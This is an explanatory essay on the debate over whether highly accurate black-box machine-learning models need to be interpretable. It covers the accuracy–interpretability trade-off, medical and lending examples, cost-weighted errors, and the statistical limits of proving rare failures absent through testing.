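# Does a Highly Accurate Black-Box Model Need to Be Explained? Accuracy, Interpretability and Rare Severe Errors

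## What is a black-box model, and what is the supposed trade-off?

A black-box model is a machine-learning model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rule for making predictions from past examples, such as using records of old loans to predict which new borrowers will repay. Hospitals, courts and lenders use such predictions in decisions about individual people, and researchers disagree about whether a very accurate model must also be understandable. Some hold that thorough testing is enough. Others answer that rare errors can be disastrous and can go unnoticed in an average score. Still others doubt that anyone has to choose between accuracy and interpretability, because a model that people can understand may predict just as well.

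The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for models too complicated for any human to comprehend and for models that their owners keep secret. COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, is a black box because its formula is proprietary. Deep neural networks are usually black boxes because of their complexity, which comes partly from their size. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) gives two other causes. A network spreads what it has learned over many internal numbers, which may mean nothing individually, and its inputs interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of the others.

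An interpretable model is built under constraints so that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. Rudin thinks no single definition will work for every field. The constraint may come from knowledge of the subject, such as a rule that predicted risk must never fall as missed payments rise. For tabular data, it is often a limit on the model's size, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

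### One loan decision made three ways

Suppose a bank is deciding on a credit application. The applicant has made one late payment, her debts come to 45% of her credit limits, and she has five accounts in good standing, with an average age of three years. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the credit-scoring company FICO uses all four kinds of input, and that it chose a simple type of model partly for its interpretability.

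The bank might use a short rule list:

1. If the applicant has made more than two late payments, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if her debt ratio is above 40% and her accounts are on average under four years old, predict default.
3. Otherwise, predict repayment.

The second rule applies, so the bank refuses. The applicant can check this by hand and see that a debt ratio of 40% would have reversed the decision. A loan officer can see that the five accounts in good standing did not affect the decision, and can object if that seems foolish.

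A large neural network would take in the same figures, perhaps with hundreds of others. It multiplies each figure by a weight, a number set during training, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. It then repeats these steps on the results, layer after layer. The final output is a single number, here a 31% chance of default. The bank lends only below 25%, so it refuses the loan. The model need not be secret, and the bank's engineers can print out every weight. But if there are a million weights, nobody can tell from the printout why this applicant came out at 31% and not at 20%.

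The bank can also keep the network and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the network has given its output. One such method runs the network on many slightly altered copies of the application, records how the 31% changes, and fits a small linear formula to the results. The bank then tells the applicant that her debt ratio counted most against her, followed by her late payment. The network and its accuracy stay the same. The explanation may be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network actually computes, or it may only agree with the network's outputs for most applications like hers. The rule list doesn't raise this doubt, because the reason the applicant receives is the calculation itself.

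To compare the models, the bank tests each one on past loans that it kept out of the training data and whose outcomes it knows. Accuracy is the share of these loans that a model classifies correctly, with every error counted equally. When the goal is to detect defaults, a false positive is a borrower whom the model marks as a defaulter but who repays, and a false negative is a borrower whom it passes but who defaults. If 100 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted and the model marks 90 people as defaulters, 70 of them correctly, it produces 20 false positives and 30 false negatives, so its accuracy is 95%. A model with 5 false positives and 45 false negatives would also be 95% accurate, but it would leave the bank with 15 more bad loans.

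### What "interpretable" can mean

A list of rules gets harder to read as it grows from three rules to three thousand. For this reason Lipton objects to calling whole families of models interpretable or opaque, and asks what a person should be able to do with the model.

The strictest demand is that a person can take in the entire model at once, which Lipton calls simulatability. Given the inputs and the model's parameters, someone could work through every calculation in a reasonable time and arrive at the prediction. The three-rule list meets this demand easily, but a deep decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, may not. Lipton argues that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list. The demand can also apply to a single prediction instead of the whole model. In a tree with thousands of branches, each prediction may follow only a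 short path, so a person can trace one decision without understanding the whole tree.

A weaker demand is decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning one can state in plain words. A large model can meet this demand, but not if its inputs are obscure, as when engineers have combined raw measurements into new variables to raise accuracy. Even a part with an obvious meaning can mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably, without those inputs, vaccination partly indicates frailty.

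Lipton also describes algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. Such a guarantee matters to an engineer who retrains a model on new data every night, but it would not help the refused applicant.

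A post hoc explanation gives her none of these. It accounts for a decision after the event, in words, as a picture, or as a set of similar past cases, and the model stays as opaque as before. Lipton points out that human decision-makers offer nothing better. Nobody can step through a loan officer's brain, and people may decide by one process and explain by another. He mentions a project in which one model chose actions in a game while researchers trained another to produce explanations like those human players had given. Such explanations can sound right without describing how the first model chose. Rudin calls a model interpretable, roughly, if people can step through it or understand its parts, so a black box with an explanation attached does not qualify, however good the explanation.

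### Where the idea of a trade-off comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known early statement of this trade-off in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He complained that most statisticians assumed a simple formula for how nature had produced their data and seldom checked how well it predicted. He wanted them to judge models by their accuracy on new cases, but warned that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict".

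Breiman's evidence came from decision trees, which he had helped to invent. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal trials and explained one large tree to a gathering of Colorado judges. One branch singled out District N as slow, and he later heard one judge tell another that he had always known those people were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He then compared them with his own method, random forests, which grows perhaps a hundred trees with some randomness in the choice of questions and combines their predictions by vote. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets he tried. The error rate fell from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data and from 12.4% to 3.4% on images of letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability,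 since no one can trace how a hundred trees arrive at their combined vote. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

These results show that a forest is more accurate than a single tree grown by CART, the algorithm that Breiman and his colleagues published in 1984. They do not rule out that another simple model could have matched the forest. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that better ways of searching for simple models have since refuted the general claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict. The accuracy gap also varied widely between data sets, which would be unexpected if the conflict were a general law.

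Fifteen years later the conflict became an assumption of government research policy. In August 2016 DARPA, the US defence department's agency for advanced research, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. Early AI systems reasoned by logic and could print out their steps, but they were brittle. The learning systems that replaced them worked better and were harder to explain. The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The day after it was published, the programme's manager, David Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective bidders a chart that plots families of methods, from neural networks to decision trees, with accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability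 on the horizontal one. DARPA wanted to fund new methods that would be easier to explain and still perform well, so it did not regard the tension as a fixed law.

Rudin picked out this chart as an example of "blind belief" in the trade-off. She objected that it is not based on data, that its axes have no units, and that it is unclear which algorithms would be run to produce it. Comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, for example, would not be a fair test of whether interpretable models are less accurate. She also objected to comparing models on one fixed data set, because in practice analysts look at their first results, correct the data and try again, and a model they can read helps them do this.

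She is right on the facts, and DARPA had never claimed otherwise. Gunning's slide has the word "notional" beside explainability. Gunning and Aha again called the chart notional when they reprinted it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), and wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension. The problem is more how others used such charts. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues collected several published rankings of this sort in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022). The rankings largely agreed, and researchers often cited them to justify further work, but nobody had checked them against real data and users.

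Herm and colleagues therefore measured both accuracy and interpretability. They trained five kinds of model on a simple table of heart data and on a harder set of brain scans. For each data set, about 100 people then looked at a picture of how each model reached a prediction and rated its quality as an explanation from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

| Model | Accuracy, heart data | Median rating, heart data | Accuracy, brain scans | Median rating, brain scans |
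|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

The neural network was the most accurate and the worst rated both times, which fits the trade-off chart. The other models did not follow the chart's curve. Linear regression, supposedly the clearest of the five, was the least accurate and still rated below the trees. On the heart data, only linear regression differed significantly from the others in accuracy, so a bank or clinic with similar data might lose very little accuracy by choosing the tree, but on the scans the same choice would lose 31 percentage points.

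The ratings are a weaker measurement than the accuracies. They measure people's impressions of a model, not whether anyone could step through it. Most participants were in their twenties, and many had no experience with AI. The random forest probably did well because participants did not see all of its trees. In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues added post hoc explanations to the network that processed the scans. Highlighting the area that mattered for the prediction, or showing similar scans, raised the median rating from 2 to 6, although the network was the same. A model's place on the horizontal axis therefore depends a good deal on what people see and on which of Lipton's senses is meant.

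The dispute over black boxes mixes two questions. The first is whether making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. The chart is about this question only, which has to be settled by experiment, and the answer may differ between a table of patients and a set of scans. The second is whether an accurate model needs to be interpretable at all, which depends on what people want from the model. Lipton remarks that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. But people may also care about which cases the model gets right, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show that. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, since a hospital could find that an interpretable model is just as accurate and still see no use for interpretability, or find that it is several points less accurate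 and insist on it anyway.

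## Why might an accurate model need no explanation?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. People who would rely on an accurate black box often point to cases like this. They think evidence that a drug or model works is enough to justify using it, and that knowing how it works is useful but optional.

### The 2017 debate

In NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued that machine learning does not need interpretability. Caruana, a Microsoft researcher who works on medical prediction, argued that it does. The debate was part of a symposium on interpretability at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers had already leaned towards Caruana's view in their announcement, NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, asserting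 that black-box models will not suffice for safe self-driving cars because engineers need ways of understanding "their rare but costly mistakes".

One person who watched the recording took LeCun's main point to be that testing is what matters in the end. LeCun compared models with drugs, which researchers test in stages, starting with animals, and noted that nobody knew how aspirin worked before about 1970. By the same account, Caruana's main point was that people can find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

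Caruana worries that the test cases usually come from the same records as the training data. If a hospital's records do not show which patients received extra care, a model can learn a misleading pattern in training and still score well on the test, because the same pattern holds there. Caruana's example was a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The test score does not reveal such a pattern, but a doctor who can read the model may notice it and object.

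The fault in this example lies in the data, so a short rule list trained on the same records could learn the same pattern. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), a paper for the same symposium, Lipton similarly complained that people blame the opacity of neural networks for problems that all models trained on labelled examples share, and that researchers seldom ask what interpretability is for. Caruana does give it a purpose, finding faults that the test data cannot reveal, but this works only if the person reading the model knows enough to recognise them. LeCun's position relies on a test that resembles real use closely enough to expose such faults, and in medicine that test may put patients at risk.

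Earlier that year, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) had said that the most accurate methods tend to be the least intelligible, and that using them in healthcare can be dangerous despite their accuracy. He therefore disagreed with LeCun even assuming that a black box is more accurate, which distinguishes his position from Rudin's.

A second dispute at the same conference is easy to confuse with this one. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, said in an award speech that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He was complaining that researchers lack a theory of why their training methods work. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but replied that in the history of technology, working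 inventions have almost always come before the theory.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows two terms from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Rahimi's complaint was closer to training opacity, while a refused borrower's complaint is about inference opacity, and a better theory of training might not help her. LeCun's historical point is therefore a good defence of building things before anyone can explain them, but it does not settle whether a bank or hospital should use a model whose individual outputs nobody can explain.

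### London's argument from medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London developed the comparison with medicine into a full argument. London's argument is the main one that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) criticize in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

London begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand because engineers understand loads and materials well enough to calculate what will happen. Engineers use the same knowledge to make the bridge safe and to explain why it is, so asking them for an explanation adds little burden.

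London argues that medicine is different because doctors know much less about the causes at work. Besides aspirin, he cites lithium, which has steadied patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Hatherley and colleagues collect other writers' examples, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. In all these cases, doctors had good evidence of benefit long before they had an explanation, if they ever got one.

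Relying on a plausible explanation can do harm, and in medicine it has sometimes taken clinical trials to show that the explanation was wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Trials also disproved the theory that led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. There was a convincing reason to expect that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would help people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, those who took the supplements had more cancer and a higher death rate than those who did not, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

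London also argues that doctors' own reasoning is opaque. Patients in a clinic often differ from the people in clinical trials, so a doctor has to judge how age or a second illness will change a treatment's effect. Nobody can inspect that judgement, and equally qualified doctors may disagree about the same patient. A hospital that rejects a model for being opaque may therefore end up relying on a doctor's judgement, which is also opaque and whose accuracy is harder to measure.

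He also doubts that doctors would learn what they want to know by reading a model. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital may treat a negative cocaine test as a sign of higher risk. A doctor who learns this still doesn't know why the two are correlated, or what would keep the patient out of hospital. She might mistake the correlation for a cause and act on it.

London concludes that developers should prove a model's accuracy for a specific task, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it. He argues that anyone who prefers a less accurate model must show that its benefits to patients make up for the extra errors. Without that evidence, he writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" (quoted in Hatherley and colleagues).

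A made-up screening programme shows why he uses the word "lethal". Suppose 1,000 of the people screened have a cancer that doctors can cure if they find it early. A black box that detects 95% of cases misses 50 people, and a readable model that detects 90% misses 100. Choosing the readable model leaves 50 more people undiagnosed, and the hospital would have to tell them how its readability benefited them.

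London objects to a blanket preference for simpler, interpretable models only in fields where people know little about causes, and only when the simpler model is less accurate than the black box. If the two are equally accurate, his argument is no reason to choose the black box.

The mastectomy example also shows less than it seems to, because the surgeons' mistake was to trust a theory about cancer that nobody had tested properly. A readable model is different because people read the calculation it performs, and they can test its predictions as thoroughly as those of a black box. Nobody in this dispute proposes reading models instead of testing them. London's cases are strong evidence against replacing a trial with a plausible explanation, but weaker evidence against asking for both. The downside of asking for both depends on how much accuracy is lost.

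The comparison with drugs is also limited, because aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital and every year, whereas a model's inputs change when a hospital buys a new scanner or records its patients differently. A past trial is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, which is presumably why London wants hospitals to keep checking their models.

### Whether people are black boxes too

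Others besides London have compared opaque models with opaque people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses the example of a written number, which people recognise at once without being able to explain how, according to the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*. The computer scientist Regina Barzilay, who helped to develop a system that predicts breast cancer from mammograms, calls the black-box problem "a myth" in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, partly because clinicians use many technologies they don't understand. The physicist Matthew Schwartz went further in 2022 and argued that people will not be able to interpret AI and do not need to. *On interpretability in AI* (2022) rejects his view, pointing to the brittleness and unexpected failures of deep learning.

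*AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts, as Lipton does, that human decisions are opaque too, but adds that a doctor, unlike a model, can have a conversation with the patient. She can ask whether the doctor took her kidney trouble into account and what would have changed the advice. The doctor's answers may not describe what went on in his brain, but they can still reveal a fact he overlooked, and he can then change his mind. Pointing out that humans are opaque too is therefore a good reply to someone who demands a full account of a model's workings, but a weaker one to someone who only wants to be able to question the decision.

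### The surgeon example

On 20 February 2020, Hinton argued for accuracy on Twitter by asking readers to suppose they had cancer and had to choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes his closing question: "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" A patient who knows only the two cure rates should clearly choose the AI, because choosing the human doubles the chance of failure from 10% to 20%, and an explanation does little to make up for a failed treatment.

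The AI researcher Kate Crawford answered, "Let's talk about the 10%." If the machine had learned mostly from operations on white men, she wrote, it might do consistently worse for women and Black people, so it matters who "you" are. A hypothetical hospital with 100 patients shows how this could happen:

| | Patients | Cured by the machine | Cured by the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group common in the training data | 80 | 76 (95%) | 64 (80%) |
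| Group rare in the training data | 20 | 14 (70%) | 16 (80%) |
| All patients | 100 | 90 (90%) | 80 (80%) |

Hinton's figures are correct for the hospital as a whole, yet a patient from the smaller group would do better with the human.

*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* examines how far the machine's failures overlap with the human's. If the machine fails only on the most severe cases, and the human fails on those and others, everyone should choose the machine. But the machine might fail on tumours of unusual shape while the human fails on small ones. A hospital that could match each patient to the better surgeon would then cure more than 90% of patients, and if each patient were curable by at least one of them, it could in principle cure everyone. The human cure rate is also an average over many surgical teams, some of which may do better than the machine and some of which may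 have taken easier cases.

Easy cases can also inflate a model's score. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) mention a fertility treatment model whose score for ranking cases was misleadingly high because the answer was obvious in many of them. They conclude that where people cannot trust reported results, they need interpretability to decide whether to trust the model.

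These objections apply more to averages than to black boxes. The hospital can answer Crawford by counting cures separately for each group, without looking inside the machine. But in the table, the machine and the human differ by only two cures in the smaller group, which could easily be chance, so the hospital would need many more operations to be sure. Groups defined by two or three characteristics at once are even smaller. A readable model might show the weakness sooner, if someone knew what to look for.

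Rudin replies that the example offers a false choice. She and her colleagues write that the dilemma is "moot once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon". They argue that interpretable networks have matched black boxes on the hardest image-recognition benchmarks, so there is no reason to expect an interpretable surgeon to be worse. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin had earlier made a similar point about a real competition, launched at the 2017 symposium, in which teams were to build a black box and then explain it. According to the abstract reproduced in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, one team submitted a fully interpretable model instead.

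The reply does not help the patient in Hinton's question, who has to choose between the surgeons that exist. It matters more to whoever decides what to build. If developers could have made an equally good interpretable surgeon but never tried, their choice created the patient's dilemma, and a regulator could reasonably ask them to try first. The reply also makes a considerable leap from results on image recognition to a robot that operates on people.

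The two camps agree about some cases. Rudin and colleagues say that people probably don't need interpretable models for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, or where a person can check the output afterwards, for example when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. But they want interpretability in self-driving cars, even very reliable ones, because after a crash someone has to be able to find out why the vision system failed.

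### What the public prefers

Hinton seems to have expected most people to choose the machine. Hatherley and colleagues cite some support for this from citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss a question before giving their view. In a 2021 study by van der Veer and colleagues, jurors were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. This comparison does not by itself show that most jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but it suggests that people want different things from a diagnosis than from, say, a hiring decision, and that a survey about "AI" in general would not show this difference.

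*Teach Me How to Learn* (2023) describes a 2020 survey that randomly assigned 264 participants a questionnaire about a diagnosis by either a human doctor or an AI system. Participants trusted the two about equally, but when the diagnosis was cancer, those who read about the AI were significantly more willing to trust it. This counts against the idea that patients instinctively reject machines, but the survey bears less directly on the question because it did not ask participants to choose between accuracy and an explanation.

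Such preferences cannot settle what hospitals should do. *Robophobia*, a law review article, argues that people's bias against decision-making machines harms people themselves, and that a single road death is not a good enough reason to reject self-driving cars. If so, some demands for explanation may express a prejudice that causes deaths, as London thinks. But a preference for accuracy can also be uninformed, if people picture an average patient without asking who makes up the 10%.

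### Whether accuracy leads to better outcomes

Hatherley and colleagues accept that doctors use many treatments they cannot explain, and they call this a powerful argument against banning opaque systems. They disagree with London about what accuracy achieves. A diagnostic model gives its output to a doctor, who may ignore or misread it, and the patient benefits only if the doctor then does something better than she would have done otherwise.

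Research on algorithm aversion finds that people tend to reject an algorithm's advice even after they have seen it perform well. They are especially likely to do so if they are experts in the subject, have seen the algorithm make even a small mistake, or find it opaque. If doctors reject a black box's advice more often than that of a model they understand, the model they understand may do more good even if it is less accurate.

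A less accurate model can lead to better decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a black box in 95% and an interpretable model in 90%. Suppose also that doctors are equally likely to follow correct and incorrect advice. If they follow the black box half the time, they will be right in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5% of cases. If they follow the interpretable model nine times out of ten, they will be right in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%. The black box would do better than this if doctors followed it in more than 60% of cases, so the result depends on how doctors behave, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

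Doctors may also want something other than the most accurate verdict. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews that Cai and colleagues held with pathologists about an AI assistant. Some wanted it to be as accurate as possible. Others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves, and one said that for this "it doesn't have to be very accurate". For a pathologist who works this way, knowing why the system picked out an area is more useful than a few extra points of accuracy.

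The objection succeeds against anyone who would choose between models by their test scores. It is less effective against London, who asks for trials that measure patients' health, because these trials reflect how doctors react to the model as well as the model's errors. If doctors ignore a black box, the trial will show little benefit. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that an interpretable model can produce better results in some circumstances, and they too would rely on evidence to determine which ones. Each side calls the other's blanket preference a lethal prejudice, but they are closer on this point than that language suggests.

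Hatherley and colleagues think that even if doctors' preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, designers have reason to accommodate it, because an unused system helps no one. A defender of accuracy could answer that hospitals should instead train doctors to trust a well-tested system. If it works, training is better than giving up accuracy, but doctors who learn to follow a black box without question will also follow it when it is wrong.

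### Whether people deserve reasons regardless of accuracy

In every argument so far, explanation is a means to fewer errors or better health. But some writers hold that an institution owes reasons to the people it judges even if explanations would not prevent any errors. The borrower refused in the earlier example may want to know whether the bank's figures about her are right, what she could change, and whether the bank considered anything it should not have, but she cannot learn these things from the model's 99% accuracy across all applicants.

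The claim that accuracy is not enough is most plausible when a decision allocates a scarce resource. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when hospitals use AI to allocate medical resources, fair procedure requires explainability as well as accuracy. If two patients need the same bed, the one who doesn't get it has an interest in knowing that the hospital weighed their claims properly. A patient who takes aspirin for a headache competes with no one and mostly wants the headache to go away, so we can learn little from London's examples about how to allocate scarce resources.

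Accuracy and transparency can diverge in decisions to stop treatment that doctors consider futile. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a major source of disputes with families is a lack of openness about whether doctors are stopping treatment because it cannot work or because the hospital needs the resources for other patients. A black-box prediction of survival does not show which reason applies. But the article also says that better predictions might make up for the loss of transparency, since a doctor who explains everything clearly may still be wrong about the patient's chances.

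*Black-box assisted medical decisions* proposes, as a compromise, that a doctor may use a black box as a "co-pilot" if she can confirm its suggestion independently. She can then give the patient her own reasons. Writers use spelling checkers this way, since they can recognize a mistake once the program points it out. But this condition works best where the machine detects things that a doctor could have noticed. If the machine's advantage lies in patterns that no doctor can check, as with Hinton's surgeon, the condition rules it out where it would help most.

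European law already gives people a right to some reasons, whatever the model's error rate. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the scoring company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it.

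The ruling does not ban black-box models. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could do this by running the network again with the borrower's debt ratio set to 40% instead of 45% and telling her whether she would still be refused. That answer would be true, and she could act on it. But she still would not know whether a ratio of 45% is a good reason to refuse her, and she could dispute that only if she knew how the network combines the ratio with its other inputs.

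## What does 99% accuracy leave out?

The organisers of the 2017 NIPS symposium were worried about rare but severe mistakes. Accuracy gives these mistakes the same weight as trivial ones, and the test data may contain no examples of them. Simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter, but it is harder to show that explaining the model would solve the problem.

### Errors of unequal cost

Suppose two models each handle 100,000 cases. A minor error causes 1 unit of loss, which could be money or harm to patients, and a severe error causes 1,000.

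| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 990 | 10 | 99% | 10,990 |
| Model B | 2,000 | 0 | 98% | 2,000 |

Model B makes twice as many errors as model A, but they cause less than a fifth as much harm. Ten severe errors, one in every 10,000 cases, account for 91% of the harm from model A. Model A would be better only if a severe error caused less than 101 times as much harm as a minor one.

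The average cost per case is called the expected loss. If c(y, d) is the cost of making decision d when the truth is y, testers can estimate it from n test cases:

expected loss ≈ [c(y₁, d₁) + c(y₂, d₂) + … + c(yₙ, dₙ)] / n

This comes to 0.11 for model A and 0.02 for model B. If every error has a cost of 1 and every correct decision a cost of 0, the formula gives the share of cases the model gets wrong, so accuracy treats all errors as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that in criminal sentencing, this would make wrongful imprisonment no worse than wrongful release. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks.

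Someone has to decide how bad each error is, and people disagree. *A Consequentialist Critique* mentions erectile dysfunction, which different patients would weigh differently against a risk of death. The usual method, which *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) sets out, is a table with one penalty for each combination of true class and decision. Every missed fracture therefore gets the same penalty. But model A's ten severe errors might be missed fractures, like many of its minor errors, but in patients who were in much more danger. The table can't penalize those errors more heavily unless somebody recorded which patients they affected.

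### Rare conditions

If 1% of people have a disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate. It has learned nothing and misses every patient.

A useful model can easily score below 99%. Suppose a screening model is used on 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are ill. It finds 900 of the ill people, misses the other 100, and wrongly flags 2,970 healthy people. That makes 3,070 errors, so its accuracy is 96.9%.

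A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine needless biopsies for each cancer found. She treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, whereas accuracy gives both errors equal weight. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore advises against accuracy for most clinical decisions and recommends measures such as net benefit, which adds credit for each ill person found and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. For this doctor, the penalty is one ninth of the credit, so the screening model scores 900 − 2,970/9 = 570 and the model that calls everyone healthy scores 0.

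When a condition is very rare, even a tiny error rate matters. *The First Positive* considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000 and a test with no false positives in 13,000 results. That record is compatible with a false positive rate of zero or of one in 13,000. Everyone who tests positive is ill if the rate is zero, but only 4.9% of them are if it is one in 13,000.

### What a clean test can prove

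Statisticians have a simple rule for deciding how much to conclude from a test without failures. Suppose a model fails severely with probability p each time anyone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes, so we can look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

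For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no severe complications. None of the published series it examined included a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. By the rule of three, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the series with the lowest upper limit, and 12 in 100 in the series with the highest.

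Suppose a black-box model passes 10,000 tests without a severe failure, and people use it 10 million times a year. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so up to about 3,000 severe failures a year would be consistent with the test results. To lower that bound to one a year, the developers would need about 30 million tests without a severe failure.

An estimate of expected loss also leaves out severe errors that don't appear in the test data. Model A makes a severe error once in 10,000 cases, so a test of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. Testers would then see about 99 minor errors from model A and 200 from model B, and would choose model A even though they had weighted every error correctly.

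Engineers faced this problem long before the current dispute. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the software just met that requirement, testers would wait on average more than a million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The computer scientist Littlewood similarly describes the reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

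*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, does the same sort of calculation for driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

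That assumes perfect driving. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers do, a test with a good chance of showing the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. Showing a 20% improvement in reported crashes of all kinds would take only three years, because crashes are much more common than deaths. Companies have since built larger fleets, which can cover the same distance in less time.

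These bounds are worst cases, and the true number of failures may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using them as cautious estimates can lead to bad decisions later, and recommends combining the test result with what people already knew. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list makes a similar objection to Kalra and Paddock, arguing that developers take many precautions, so there is some evidence of a car's safety before its first mile. But the contributor adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified before it.

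Clean tests are still useful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much it should change anyone's mind about a language model if 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers produce none. This result is about 14 times as likely if the model's rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. Testing is therefore a good way to rule out common failures but not rare ones, and a developer can work out beforehand which kind a test can address.

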